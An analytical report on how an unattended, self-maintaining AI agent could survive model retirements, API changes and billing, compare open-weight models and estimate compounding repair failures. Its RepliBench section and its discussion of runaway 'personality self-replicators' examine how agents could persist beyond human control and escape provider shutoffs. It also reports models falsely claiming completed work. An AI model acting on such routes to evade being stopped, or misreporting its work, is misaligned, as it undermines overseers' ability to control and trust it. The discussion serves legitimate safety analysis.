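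OpenRouter also offers model names that always point to the newest model in a family, such as `~anthropic/claude-sonnet-latest`. The reply includes the name of the model that answered. If the new model does not support the old reasoning setting, OpenRouter changes it to the nearest supported value, whereas a request that names a specific model may get an error. If the procurement agent listed `~openai/gpt-latest` first and the Claude name second, it could keep running through several retirements without any changes.

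The agent could still get stuck if the model family ends, because OpenRouter then returns an error. This can happen when providers change how they divide their models. OpenAI's replacement for GPT-5 mini is GPT-6.1 Terra, and its replacement for GPT-5 nano is GPT-6 Luna. Google's Gemini 3 models had names such as Pro and Flash, while the Gemini 4 models are called Argon, Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen. The router is also an outside service that the agent cannot pin, so the agent still faces one source of forced change instead of several. A fallback list that starts with the router and ends with a key held directly at a provider would cover both cases.

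A list of specific models also goes out of date. If the operator had listed Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash in autumn 2026, typical service lives suggest that all three would be retired by about mid-2028. The agent has to update the list while at least one model on it still works.

Spare models may also become unavailable before they retire. On 18 September 2026 Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, but said the models were not deprecated. An operator who had listed Gemini 2.5 Flash as a spare and never called it might have been unable to use it. Six weeks later Google deprecated both 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. A monthly test call to every model on the list would establish past use and reveal expired keys.

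Price matters for an agent with a fixed amount of money. Google's introductory price for Gemini 4 Carbon ended on 30 November 2026, and the rate doubled to $4 for input and $20 for output per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The increase would add little to the costs of the procurement agent, which reads a few dozen notices a day, but an agent that works around the clock could run out of money in half the time. Conway Automaton, software for agents that pay their own costs, switches to a cheaper model when funds run low.

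### When the request format changes

Moving to a new model is easy when it accepts requests written for the old one. Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, is an example of the harder case, where the new model rejects them.

For years most programs called language models through a format called Chat Completions, which OpenAI introduced and many other companies copied. OpenAI built a successor called Responses. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, Chat Completions takes a list of messages and returns one or more choices, each containing a message. Responses returns a single response object and uses separate typed items for messages, tool calls and tool results. Code written for one format would look for the answer in the wrong place in the other.

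Codex originally supported both formats, so people could use it with other companies' models. Most outside services offer only Chat Completions, according to a code comment in *Added deprecation notice for "chat" wire_api (#7897)*. Codex began showing users a deprecation warning, and in early 2026 OpenAI removed Chat Completions support in a change titled *chore: nuke chat/completions API*, which touched 49 files and deleted 2,931 lines. When Luo and colleagues built their upgrade benchmark, they could test Codex only with GPT-5.5 because versions after 0.94.0 lacked the interface that their connections to Claude and Gemini needed.

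In such a case the model still exists and the key still works, but the harness can no longer communicate with the model. Some users fixed this by changing one line of configuration from `chat` to `responses`, which works if the service running the model supports the new format properly. In *Deprecating chat/completions support in Codex*, one user reported that the latest version of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, did not work with Codex through the new format.

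If the procurement agent ran on Codex with another company's model, pinning Codex at version 0.94.0 would have prevented the failure. Pinning would not help if the next model the agent needed accepted only the new Responses format, which OpenAI already recommends for GPT-5 Pro's replacement. Vaughan (2026) wrote in May, in *The Completions-to-Responses Migration Pack*, that the retirement of Chat Completions was well under way, but OpenAI's list of coming shutdowns does not include Chat Completions.

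An agent with a working model can probably manage this kind of change. Vaughan describes a free toolkit from OpenAI that helps a coding agent convert a program from Chat Completions to Responses, and OpenAI suggests on its retirement page asking Codex to move a project to a new model. The work resembles the harder dependency upgrades. One task in Luo and colleagues' benchmark is to move a program from version 3 to version 4 of OpenAI's library, which changes both how the program sets up its connection and how it makes a call. A solution that changes only the import lines fails the test. The procurement agent's harness probably calls the model from only one or two places, so the agent would be less likely to overlook one.

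Redirecting a retired model's name to a newer model can still break a harness. Google lists several breaking changes between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the model that now replaces it. The new model has a different setting for the amount of reasoning and stricter checks on tool calls. It also no longer lets the harness write the opening of the model's answer, a common trick for getting output in a fixed format. A harness that relied on that trick could start failing on 1 December even though the model name still worked. OpenClaw's fallback list might not help, because OpenClaw usually stops when a request is badly formed instead of trying the next entry. By default, OpenRouter moves to the next entry on its list after any error.

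Even an official replacement can be short-lived. OpenAI's Assistants API, which kept an agent's instructions and conversations on OpenAI's servers, shut down on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's migration guide, which turns each assistant into a stored prompt. But OpenAI had announced in June that stored prompts would end on 30 November, and it now advises developers to keep prompts in their own code. Anyone who followed the guide in August had to move again within about three months. An agent that keeps its instructions in a file on its own server avoids both moves.

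### Accounts, payment and approval

Switching to another model from the same provider usually doesn't require a new account. To use another company's model, the agent needs an account, a key and a way to pay, and it may have to supply an address, a phone number or a bank card that it does not have. Some models also require approval. According to OpenAI's August 2026 *Changelog*, only approved defenders can use the company's two Daybreak tiers for cybersecurity work. Such checks are meant to confirm that the account has a responsible person or organisation, which the procurement agent no longer has.

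The operator could have done all of this in an afternoon before leaving. One funded account with a routing service would give the agent access to dozens of models, and one such service, OpenRouter, accepts requests in several formats, including Chat Completions, Responses and Anthropic's own. Payment may be the easiest part of setting up a backup model. Google offers Gemini 4 Hydrogen on a free tier, and an agent that works once a day might stay within its limits, though it would still need an API key.

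A second account can also let the agent keep its old model for longer, which postpones any change in behaviour. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so the agent could switch to one of them if that service retires the model later. Hosted open-weight models can have deadlines too, because Google Cloud retires the open models it hosts, and calls to them then fail.

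### How a different model behaves in the same harness

A new model can answer every call without an error and still do the job worse. Operators usually adjust their prompts to suit one model, and the same prompts may work differently on the next. Google Cloud's migration guide warns that these differences are hard to predict without testing the prompts.

In a forum reply under *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one developer complained that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, since withdrawn, had done a simple task reliably, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash invented material 90% of the time. The developer mentioned thousands of logs but did not publish them, and did not say whether anyone had rewritten the prompt. This anecdote covers only one task, but it suggests that a newer and generally stronger model isn't always a safe replacement.

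The procurement agent is more likely to produce a summary that stops halfway. Many recent models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and this can count towards the harness's output limit. Rinkesh's output from Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped after about 5,900 tokens, and someone replying on the forum gave hidden reasoning as one cause. Google has warned that Gemini 4 Carbon, which takes over requests for Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December 2026, may reason for longer on complex tasks. It advises developers to check their output limits and waiting times before then.

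Tool calls can change as well. In September 2026 Google released a new version of its hosted Antigravity agent and shut down the old one 18 days later. The old version wrote a file by calling `write_file` with a path and the content. The new one calls `write_to_file` and passes them as `TargetFile` and `CodeContent`. It also edits files by replacing a range of lines, whereas the old version rewrote the whole file. A program that read only the agent's final text just had to change the version name, but one that carried out the tool calls itself needed new code for most of them.

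Luo and colleagues' upgrade benchmark gives the best measure of how much the harness affects a model swap, because it tested the same three models in three harnesses. The table shows how many more or fewer of the 203 tasks an agent would complete if it replaced GPT-5.5 and kept its harness.

| Harness | Tasks solved with GPT-5.5 | Change to Claude Opus 4.8 | Change to Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
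| Copilot CLI | 100 | −12 | −43 |
| OpenCode | 81 | −2 | −28 |
| Claude Code | 70 | +14 | −13 |

Switching to Claude Opus 4.8 lowered the score in Copilot CLI and raised it in Claude Code. Differences of a dozen tasks could be partly due to chance, but the pattern suggests that an agent can't tell from a general ranking which model will suit its harness. The choice of harness also affected some models more than others. GPT-5.5's score varied by 30 tasks between harnesses, Opus 4.8's by nine and Gemini's by four.

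Gemini had a similar number of failures in each harness, but it failed in different ways. In OpenCode, it made no effective upgrade in 70 of its 150 failures, compared with 20 of 146 in Copilot CLI and 7 of 146 in Claude Code. If an agent switched to a model like this, the model might often leave repairs undone that it would attempt in another harness.

These comparisons are between competing companies' models, and a successor from the same company would probably fit the harness better. The earlier examples are more encouraging. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improved harness still helped after a change of model, DeepSeek V4 Flash took over another model's compiler, and newer models in SWE-CI always outscored older ones from the same company. Over several years, a self-maintaining agent would probably get better at repairs with each model swap, as long as it still worked afterward.

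Picking out bridge repairs is also much easier than repairing software, and almost any current model could do it. The main risk for the procurement agent is that the form of the answer changes, for example through a missing field or a cut-off summary. Its tests of the finished summary would catch most of these changes. To catch changes in judgement, such as whether a railway viaduct counts as a bridge, it needs the old model's answers for comparison. It can collect them between the retirement announcement and the shutdown, or routinely save a few weeks of procurement notices and summaries. If the provider redirects the old model's name to a new model, the agent may get no error or readable warning. It should therefore also check the model name in each reply, if the service reports which model answered, and rerun the saved notices whenever that name changes.

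## Could an open-weight model keep the agent going?

All the replacement models considered so far belong to companies that can switch them off. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. A downloaded copy has no retirement date, so the procurement agent could pin it like a library version and keep it for ten years. But someone would have to supply the hardware, and the best open models need several of the most expensive chips on the market.

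### Hosted copies and private copies

Many people use open-weight models by sending requests to a company that runs the model on its own servers and charges by the token, as with a closed model. An agent that relies on such a host faces the same problems as it would with a closed model. Keys expire, Google Cloud retires the open models it hosts, and prices change. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August 2026.

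Any company can serve an open-weight model, so an agent can change hosts and keep the model its prompts were written for. This avoids most of the testing that a new model requires, but it works only while somebody wants to host the old one. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on the routing service OpenRouter had open weights, but a host has little reason to keep an old model loaded once customers stop using it.

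The alternative is to run a private copy on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most language models run on. The operator needs the weights and a program to serve them, such as the free vLLM. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for the leading open model, shows that vLLM accepts requests in the Chat Completions format. A harness written for that format could therefore keep working even after every commercial provider had dropped the format. The operator can also pin both the weights and the server program, which makes the model a dependency that the agent can freeze, unlike a commercial service.

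But an agent that runs its own open-weight model has to do the provider's work. The server program can crash, a GPU can fail, and the hosting company can stop offering the type of machine the agent uses. If the model shares a machine with the harness, a full disk could stop both. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 24% named maintenance and updates as a challenge with open models, and 23% named the difficulty of deploying them.

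### Memory and hourly cost

NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn’t Enough* (2026) explains that running a very large model locally means keeping all its weights in GPU memory. The amount needed is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 16 bits, a common precision, each parameter takes two bytes. Quantisation stores the parameters less precisely, often at 4 bits, which cuts the size to a quarter and usually reduces quality somewhat.

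Qwen3.8-27B is a small model that Ganglani (2026), in *Qwen 4 27B?*, describes as free under an Apache licence. Its 27 billion parameters need 54 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on one 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 card, with 42 GB left for the text it is processing. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed such cards at $0.80 to $1.46 an hour in mid-November 2026. At 4 bits the model needs about 13.5 GB, and InsiderLLM's *Qwen3-Coder on RTX 3090 and 3060* reports tests of similar models on a single consumer card.

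Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts its size at 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and about 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Actual files tend to be somewhat larger than multiplying parameters by bits suggests, partly because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size of Kimi K3, the model K3.1 Pro is built on, as 1.56 TB.

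PyTorchKR's *GPU 한 장에 안 들어가는 GLM-5.3 753B 모델을 DGX Station 2대에 나눠* (2026) describes a version of NVIDIA's GB300 chip with 252 GB of memory. Seven of these could hold the model's 1.56 TB, but engineers usually spread a model over eight, and *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (杨, 2026) reports tests of Kimi K3 on groups of 8 and 16. Eight provide 2,016 GB, which leaves about 450 GB for the text the model is processing. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the price of the closely related B300 at $10.85 per GPU-hour in late November, so eight B300s would cost $86.80 an hour.

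The table adds GLM-5.3, a mid-sized open model whose 4-bit version takes 464 GB.

| Model | Parameters | Weights in memory | Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB (16-bit) | One RTX PRO 6000 | $0.80–1.46 | $19–35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 464 GB (4-bit) | Two GB300 | $21.70 | $521 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | About 1.56 TB (mostly 4-bit) | Eight GB300 | $86.80 | $2,083 |

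These figures are rough. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for the older H100 chip, almost 30% above the price renters actually paid.

Hosted access to the same model is far cheaper for a single agent. PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) gives Moonshot's own price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the procurement agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 each day, it pays 60 cents a day. Renting the eight chips for even one hour a day would cost over a hundred times as much.

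Even an agent that worked around the clock would pay more to rent chips for a large model than to buy the same output from a host. In the tests that 杨 reports, Kimi K3 generated up to 842 tokens a second for a single request on 16 chips, or about three million tokens an hour. That many tokens would cost $30 in output charges at Moonshot's price for K3.1 Pro, while the 16 chips rent for $174 an hour. A host can charge less because it serves many customers at once. An agent with a modest budget can therefore run a small model itself or pay for access to a large one, but it can hardly afford to run a large one itself.

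### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model had reached its score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. On that date, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

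Earlier flagship releases were mostly two to six months behind when they came out: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

Other measures give longer lags.

| Measure | Open models behind by |
| --- | --- |
| Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
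| Length of task completed, Mozilla's estimate | 4.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The second row comes from Epoch AI, a research group. The last two come from *How far behind are open models?*, which separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how a model performs on work it has never seen.

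The third row uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. At a success rate of 50%, the horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that their horizon is 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times that of open models. The horizon of open models doubled every 3.9 months, so they would catch up if both trends continued, but their faster growth may partly reflect a late start.

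These lags matter less for an agent that only needs to keep doing the same job. Closed models typically stay in service for 12 to 17 months, which is longer than even the lag on private benchmarks. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026. Nine days earlier, Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3, which by Raschka's measure outscored every closed model released before late April. An agent that had used Opus 4.1 until then could have switched to an open model that was stronger overall.

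### Scores on repair and long coding tasks

A general index may hide weaknesses in the work that self-maintenance requires. Published scores on the most relevant tasks differ widely.

| Test | Task | Open model | Closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Realistic command-line work | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 65.7% | Claude Opus 5.5: 66.4%; GPT-6 Astra: 58.2% |
| FrontierSWE | Resolving software-engineering tickets | Kimi K3: 81.2 | Claude Fable 5: 86.6 |
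| ProgramBench | Rebuilding a whole program | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 31.5 | 65.0 |
| Incident-Arena | Lasting repairs to a live service | GLM-5.3: 31% | GPT-6 Astra: 59%; Claude Opus 5.5: 54% |
| BigBag | Reusable repairs for broken Java upgrades | DeepSeek-v3.2: 29 of 157 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 66 of 157 |

The Terminal-Bench result comes from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and most of the scores Mozilla collected, including those for FrontierSWE, also come from the models' developers. In the two repair tests run by researchers with no model to sell, the open models succeeded about half as often as the closed ones. Neither test included Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger than GLM-5.3 and much newer than DeepSeek-v3.2, so the gap in repair is probably smaller now. The ProgramBench gap is harder to interpret. In September Mozilla still listed that benchmark among the ones Kimi K3 won, so either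 the closed models improved greatly within weeks or the two comparisons used different rules.

The Agent Arena ranking offers some independent evidence from real use. It estimates from users' sessions how much better or worse each model does than average. 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro, after more than 17,500 long sessions, ranked first among open models and 13th overall. Its reliability in running shell commands was 7.9% above average, while Kimi K3's had been 4.5% below. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so open models can improve on this kind of work within a few months.

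The skill the procurement agent needs is fixed, because renaming a field doesn't get harder when the best closed model improves. Open models appear to have reached that level. EvoX Genesis used the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash to write its C compiler, with a structure that limited and checked each change. For the upgrades that closed models fail in half their attempts, an open model would probably need more tries and better tests.

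### What a small model can do

The models an agent could afford to run privately are much weaker than the top model. Mozilla found that the best model that can run on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that can run on a single GPU scored 23 points below it.

*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes using small Qwen models in a software business. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis would not trust the models unsupervised. They got stuck in endless loops and made things up, especially when quantised to fit a consumer card. This is one user's experience from June 2026, and newer small models have appeared since. In November, *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) presented Qwen3.8-27B as a model for agentic coding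 on a developer's own machine. A developer can stop a model that gets stuck in a loop, but an abandoned agent would need a time limit set in ordinary code.

Some of the apparent weakness of open-weight models comes from the harness, the software that runs their output. In InsiderLLM's test on short programming problems, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 61%, while the general model Qwen3.6-27B solved 84%. In two-thirds of Qwen3-Coder's failures, the code was correct but was followed by an explanation, and the test program tried to run both. The two models tied on another set of problems. An agent with Qwen3-Coder as its backup would have hit the same problem on its first repair, unless someone had tested the model in that harness first.

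A small model stored on the disk could still make emergency repairs. If Anthropic retired the procurement agent's model without warning, the small model could read the error message and Anthropic's table of replacements, then propose new settings. Quantised to 13.5 GB, it could run on an ordinary server with enough memory and no GPU. It would be very slow, but speed hardly matters for a repair that may take all night. A script would have to start the model, test the new settings and restore the old ones if the test call failed.

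### Setting up a model on a new machine

If the operator has not prepared a private copy, the agent would have to rent a suitable machine, install the server program, load the weights and keep everything running. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this kind of work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The models could start machines at cloud providers but had trouble setting up agents that ran robustly and persistently.

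AISI's own report, *RepliBench*, also found that models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, where they worked with clearly defined interfaces, but poorly at deploying onto it and maintaining access. In one task, the agent had to start a model and an agent program on another machine, and the new agent then had to do the same. Some failures had little to do with technical skill. Models handed in incomplete solutions, stopped early, or said they had finished without doing anything.

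These results are now dated. The best model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and AISI's next results, in December 2025, covered models only up to the third quarter of that year. The tests also covered staying out of human control, which an abandoned agent with a paid server doesn't need to do, so poor persistence scores are little evidence about whether such an agent could keep a model server running.

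Serving a small model is now easy, since vLLM can download the weights and start serving them with a couple of commands. Large models are still harder to serve. NVIDIA's instructions for GLM-5.3 require a direct link between two machines, and PyTorchKR reports that NVIDIA labels them experimental and limits the context to 98,304 tokens because of how the server program allocates memory. An agent that followed such instructions two years later might find that they, too, no longer worked.

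### Do the model providers remain the place to stop an agent?

In early 2026, people concerned about runaway agents began to discuss what they called personality self-replicators. Their argument was that an agent is easy to copy because little distinguishes it from other agents. The files that define an OpenClaw agent's instructions and character total about 50 KB, and the harness is public. Such an agent could continue on another server without hosting a model, because it calls one over the internet. Kimi K3's weights are about 30 million times larger than those files.

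According to the argument, this also makes the agent dependent, because it needs a capable model for every step and the open models of the time were too weak for long tasks. The main way to stop an unwanted agent was therefore to cut off its access to the few companies with good enough models, which would leave it with nothing adequate to switch to.

One reply was that this would hold only for a while, because open models would match the closed models of early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, within six to nine months. They would still trail the newest closed models, but an agent able to run a computer as well as Opus 4.6 could already maintain itself.

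Current results support the reply on timing. In April 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 58.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing bugs in real projects, against 53.4 for Opus 4.6 (aibestat, *Kimi K2.6*). That is a single public benchmark, and bug fixes are shorter than the tasks the argument is about. Kimi K3 is better evidence, because by late July it had overtaken Opus 4.6 on Raschka's broader index. Even if open models lag by eight to ten months, as private benchmarks suggest, one would match Opus 4.6 around the end of 2026.

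But the codebase benchmarks give some reason to doubt the reply's assumption that matching Opus 4.6 would be enough. In SWE-Milestone, Opus 4.6 kept adding features while its regressions accumulated. That level of skill could be enough for an agent that makes a few small edits a year, but it might not be for one that keeps rewriting itself.

Hardware for a leading open model costs $87 an hour, so nearly every agent that uses one will rent it from a host, which can still cut the agent off by closing its account. Closing one account stops the agent only if no other host will serve it, so the power to stop it is spread across many companies instead of a few. An agent that uses a small private model doesn't depend on a model provider, but its model is much less able to repair it.

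An abandoned agent that runs on a closed model will stop working when the provider retires that model on its ordinary schedule, even if nobody decides to stop the agent, unless it switches to another model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it everywhere, so an agent using one loses access only when the last available host drops the model or the agent's own hardware fails.

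## How do errors add up over a long unattended run?

Over five years, the procurement agent would have to change its model about four times. Suppose the web service, keys and server require eight more changes, for a total of twelve repairs. An agent that usually succeeds at a single repair may still fail at one of the twelve, and nobody would be there to fix the failure.

### If every failed repair is fatal

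In the simplest model, each repair succeeds with probability p, no repair affects the others, and the first failure ends the agent. The agent therefore survives n repairs with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that one repair succeeds | Chance of surviving 12 repairs | Number of repairs at which survival falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 693 |

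The last column is ln(0.5) / ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that a small gain in reliability has a large effect once p is high, though people usually cite pⁿ to show how errors compound. Raising p by nine percentage points, from 0.9 to 0.99, lets the agent take about ten times as many steps before its chance of an error-free run falls to 50%.

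### Retries and faults that never yield

An agent can survive a failed repair if it can restore the old code and try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time, independently of the others. Five attempts would then repair 31 of every 32 faults, and the chance of surviving twelve faults would rise from 0.02% with one attempt each to 68%. With ten attempts it would be 99%.

But an agent that misunderstands a fault will probably misunderstand it on the next attempt too. In the extreme case, it always repairs half of the faults and never repairs the other half. It still succeeds in half of its first attempts, but retries don't help, so its chance of surviving twelve faults stays at 0.02%.

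Real agents fall between the two cases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every run and another third on no run, so retries could help only with the remaining third. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a similar result for all of METR's data. When an agent attempted the same task several times, every attempt had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

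If an agent cannot repair a share u of faults however often it tries, its chance of surviving n faults is at most (1 − u)ⁿ. In DEPBENCH, the benchmark of broken dependency upgrades, all ten configurations failed on the same 65 of the 203 tasks. If u were 65/203, or 32%, the agent would have at most about a 1% chance of surviving twelve faults.

A second model would raise that limit only a little. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 failed on 77 tasks in all four of its harnesses, and that the Claude and Gemini configurations solved only 12 of them. Models from different companies evidently fail on much the same upgrades, so a fallback model protects an agent better against model retirement than against a hard repair.

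The 1% figure illustrates the formula and is not a forecast for the procurement agent. DEPBENCH's tasks are harder than most upgrades, and further attempts would probably solve some of the 65. Pinning also reduces n, and if only the four model changes remained, the same u would give a limit of 21%. The agent's other forced changes, such as a renamed field, are also easier than most of the benchmark's tasks. With a u of 2%, the limit for twelve faults would be 78%. An even chance of surviving all twelve requires a u below 5.6%.

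### Time horizons

DEPBENCH covers one kind of hard repair, while METR's time horizons are based on a much wider range of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Many of those tasks are short, so the horizons could suggest how reliable an agent is on small jobs. For each agent, METR fits a curve of success rate against the time a skilled person would need for a task. The 50% horizon, T50, is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

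The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended. An agent with a two-hour horizon might take 20 minutes to finish a task that would take a person two hours, or it might run for years on five-minute tasks.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Six months earlier, METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The update added much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable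 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

An agent with a T50 of a working week fails half the time on tasks that would take a person that long. The procurement agent's repairs might take a person only half an hour, so the relevant figure is its failure rate on much shorter tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced T50, found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than T50, and that there was too little data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. METR does not publish a 99% horizon either. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

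### Ord's half-life

Without direct measurements, the 99% horizon has to come from an assumption about the shape of the curve. The simplest is in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is the same however far it has already got. The minutes are those a person would need. Success then declines with task length as a radioactive substance decays, with T50 as the half-life:

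S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t. Doubling the length squares the chance, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. To find the length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, set S(t) to 0.99 and solve:

t = T50 × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ T50 / 69

The 90% horizon is therefore about one seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about one seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about one seven-hundredth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

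Ord suggested that a long task might consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ, as before, but n counts minutes of work instead of repairs. This model also implies that agents seldom recover from their own mistakes, because a mistake they recovered from would not end the task.

The evidence for a constant hazard was reasonable but not strong. The exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one number to estimate for each agent instead of two. It predicted that the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the measured ratio was 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The people METR tested did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give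 them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds a number k to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, as with a part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. A falling hazard means that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, compared with about 0.37 for humans. Because of this result, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

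A falling hazard may help on long runs, but it lowers the success rate on short repairs if T50 stays the same, because more of the failures come early. The table assumes a T50 of 40 hours and twelve repairs that would each take a person half an hour. The middle row uses METR's type of curve, S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β), with β chosen so that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Curve | 99% horizon | One half-hour repair | All twelve repairs |
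| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 35 minutes | 99.1% | 90% |
| METR's type of curve | 12 minutes | 97.8% | 76% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2 minutes | 95.1% | 55% |

The three curves coincide at 40 hours but diverge for the repairs the procurement agent would make. Existing data are not enough to choose between them. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. Ord notes that the 99% horizons these two curves predict differ by a factor of 20, and calls the horizons "deeply uncertain".

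ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimates that errors in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a T50 of 40 hours and a constant hazard, the chance that all twelve repairs succeed would then be between 79% and 96%, though the choice of curve affects that chance more.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drop the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They find that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30. If that holds for repairs, an agent would gain little reliability by splitting a half-hour repair into five-minute pieces, because each piece would be almost as likely to fail as the whole.

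The hazard can also seem to fall within a task when it doesn't, because attempts at harder tasks tend to fail sooner and leave mostly easier ones. Suppose agents attempt equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, and that in each hour of work, half of the remaining attempts at hard tasks fail, along with 5% of those at easy tasks. In the first hour, 27.5% of all attempts fail. By the sixth, almost all the remaining attempts are at easy tasks, and only about 7% fail. The overall hazard has dropped by three-quarters, although the hazard within each task stayed constant. Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that no curve of success against task length, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

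Zhao then used the repeated attempts in METR's data to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. The results pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer data. But this reading assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments show that this can be false. The open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

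The experiment used small models on artificial tasks, so it does not give an error rate for repairs. It does suggest an easy precaution, giving the agent only the log lines and files that a repair needs.

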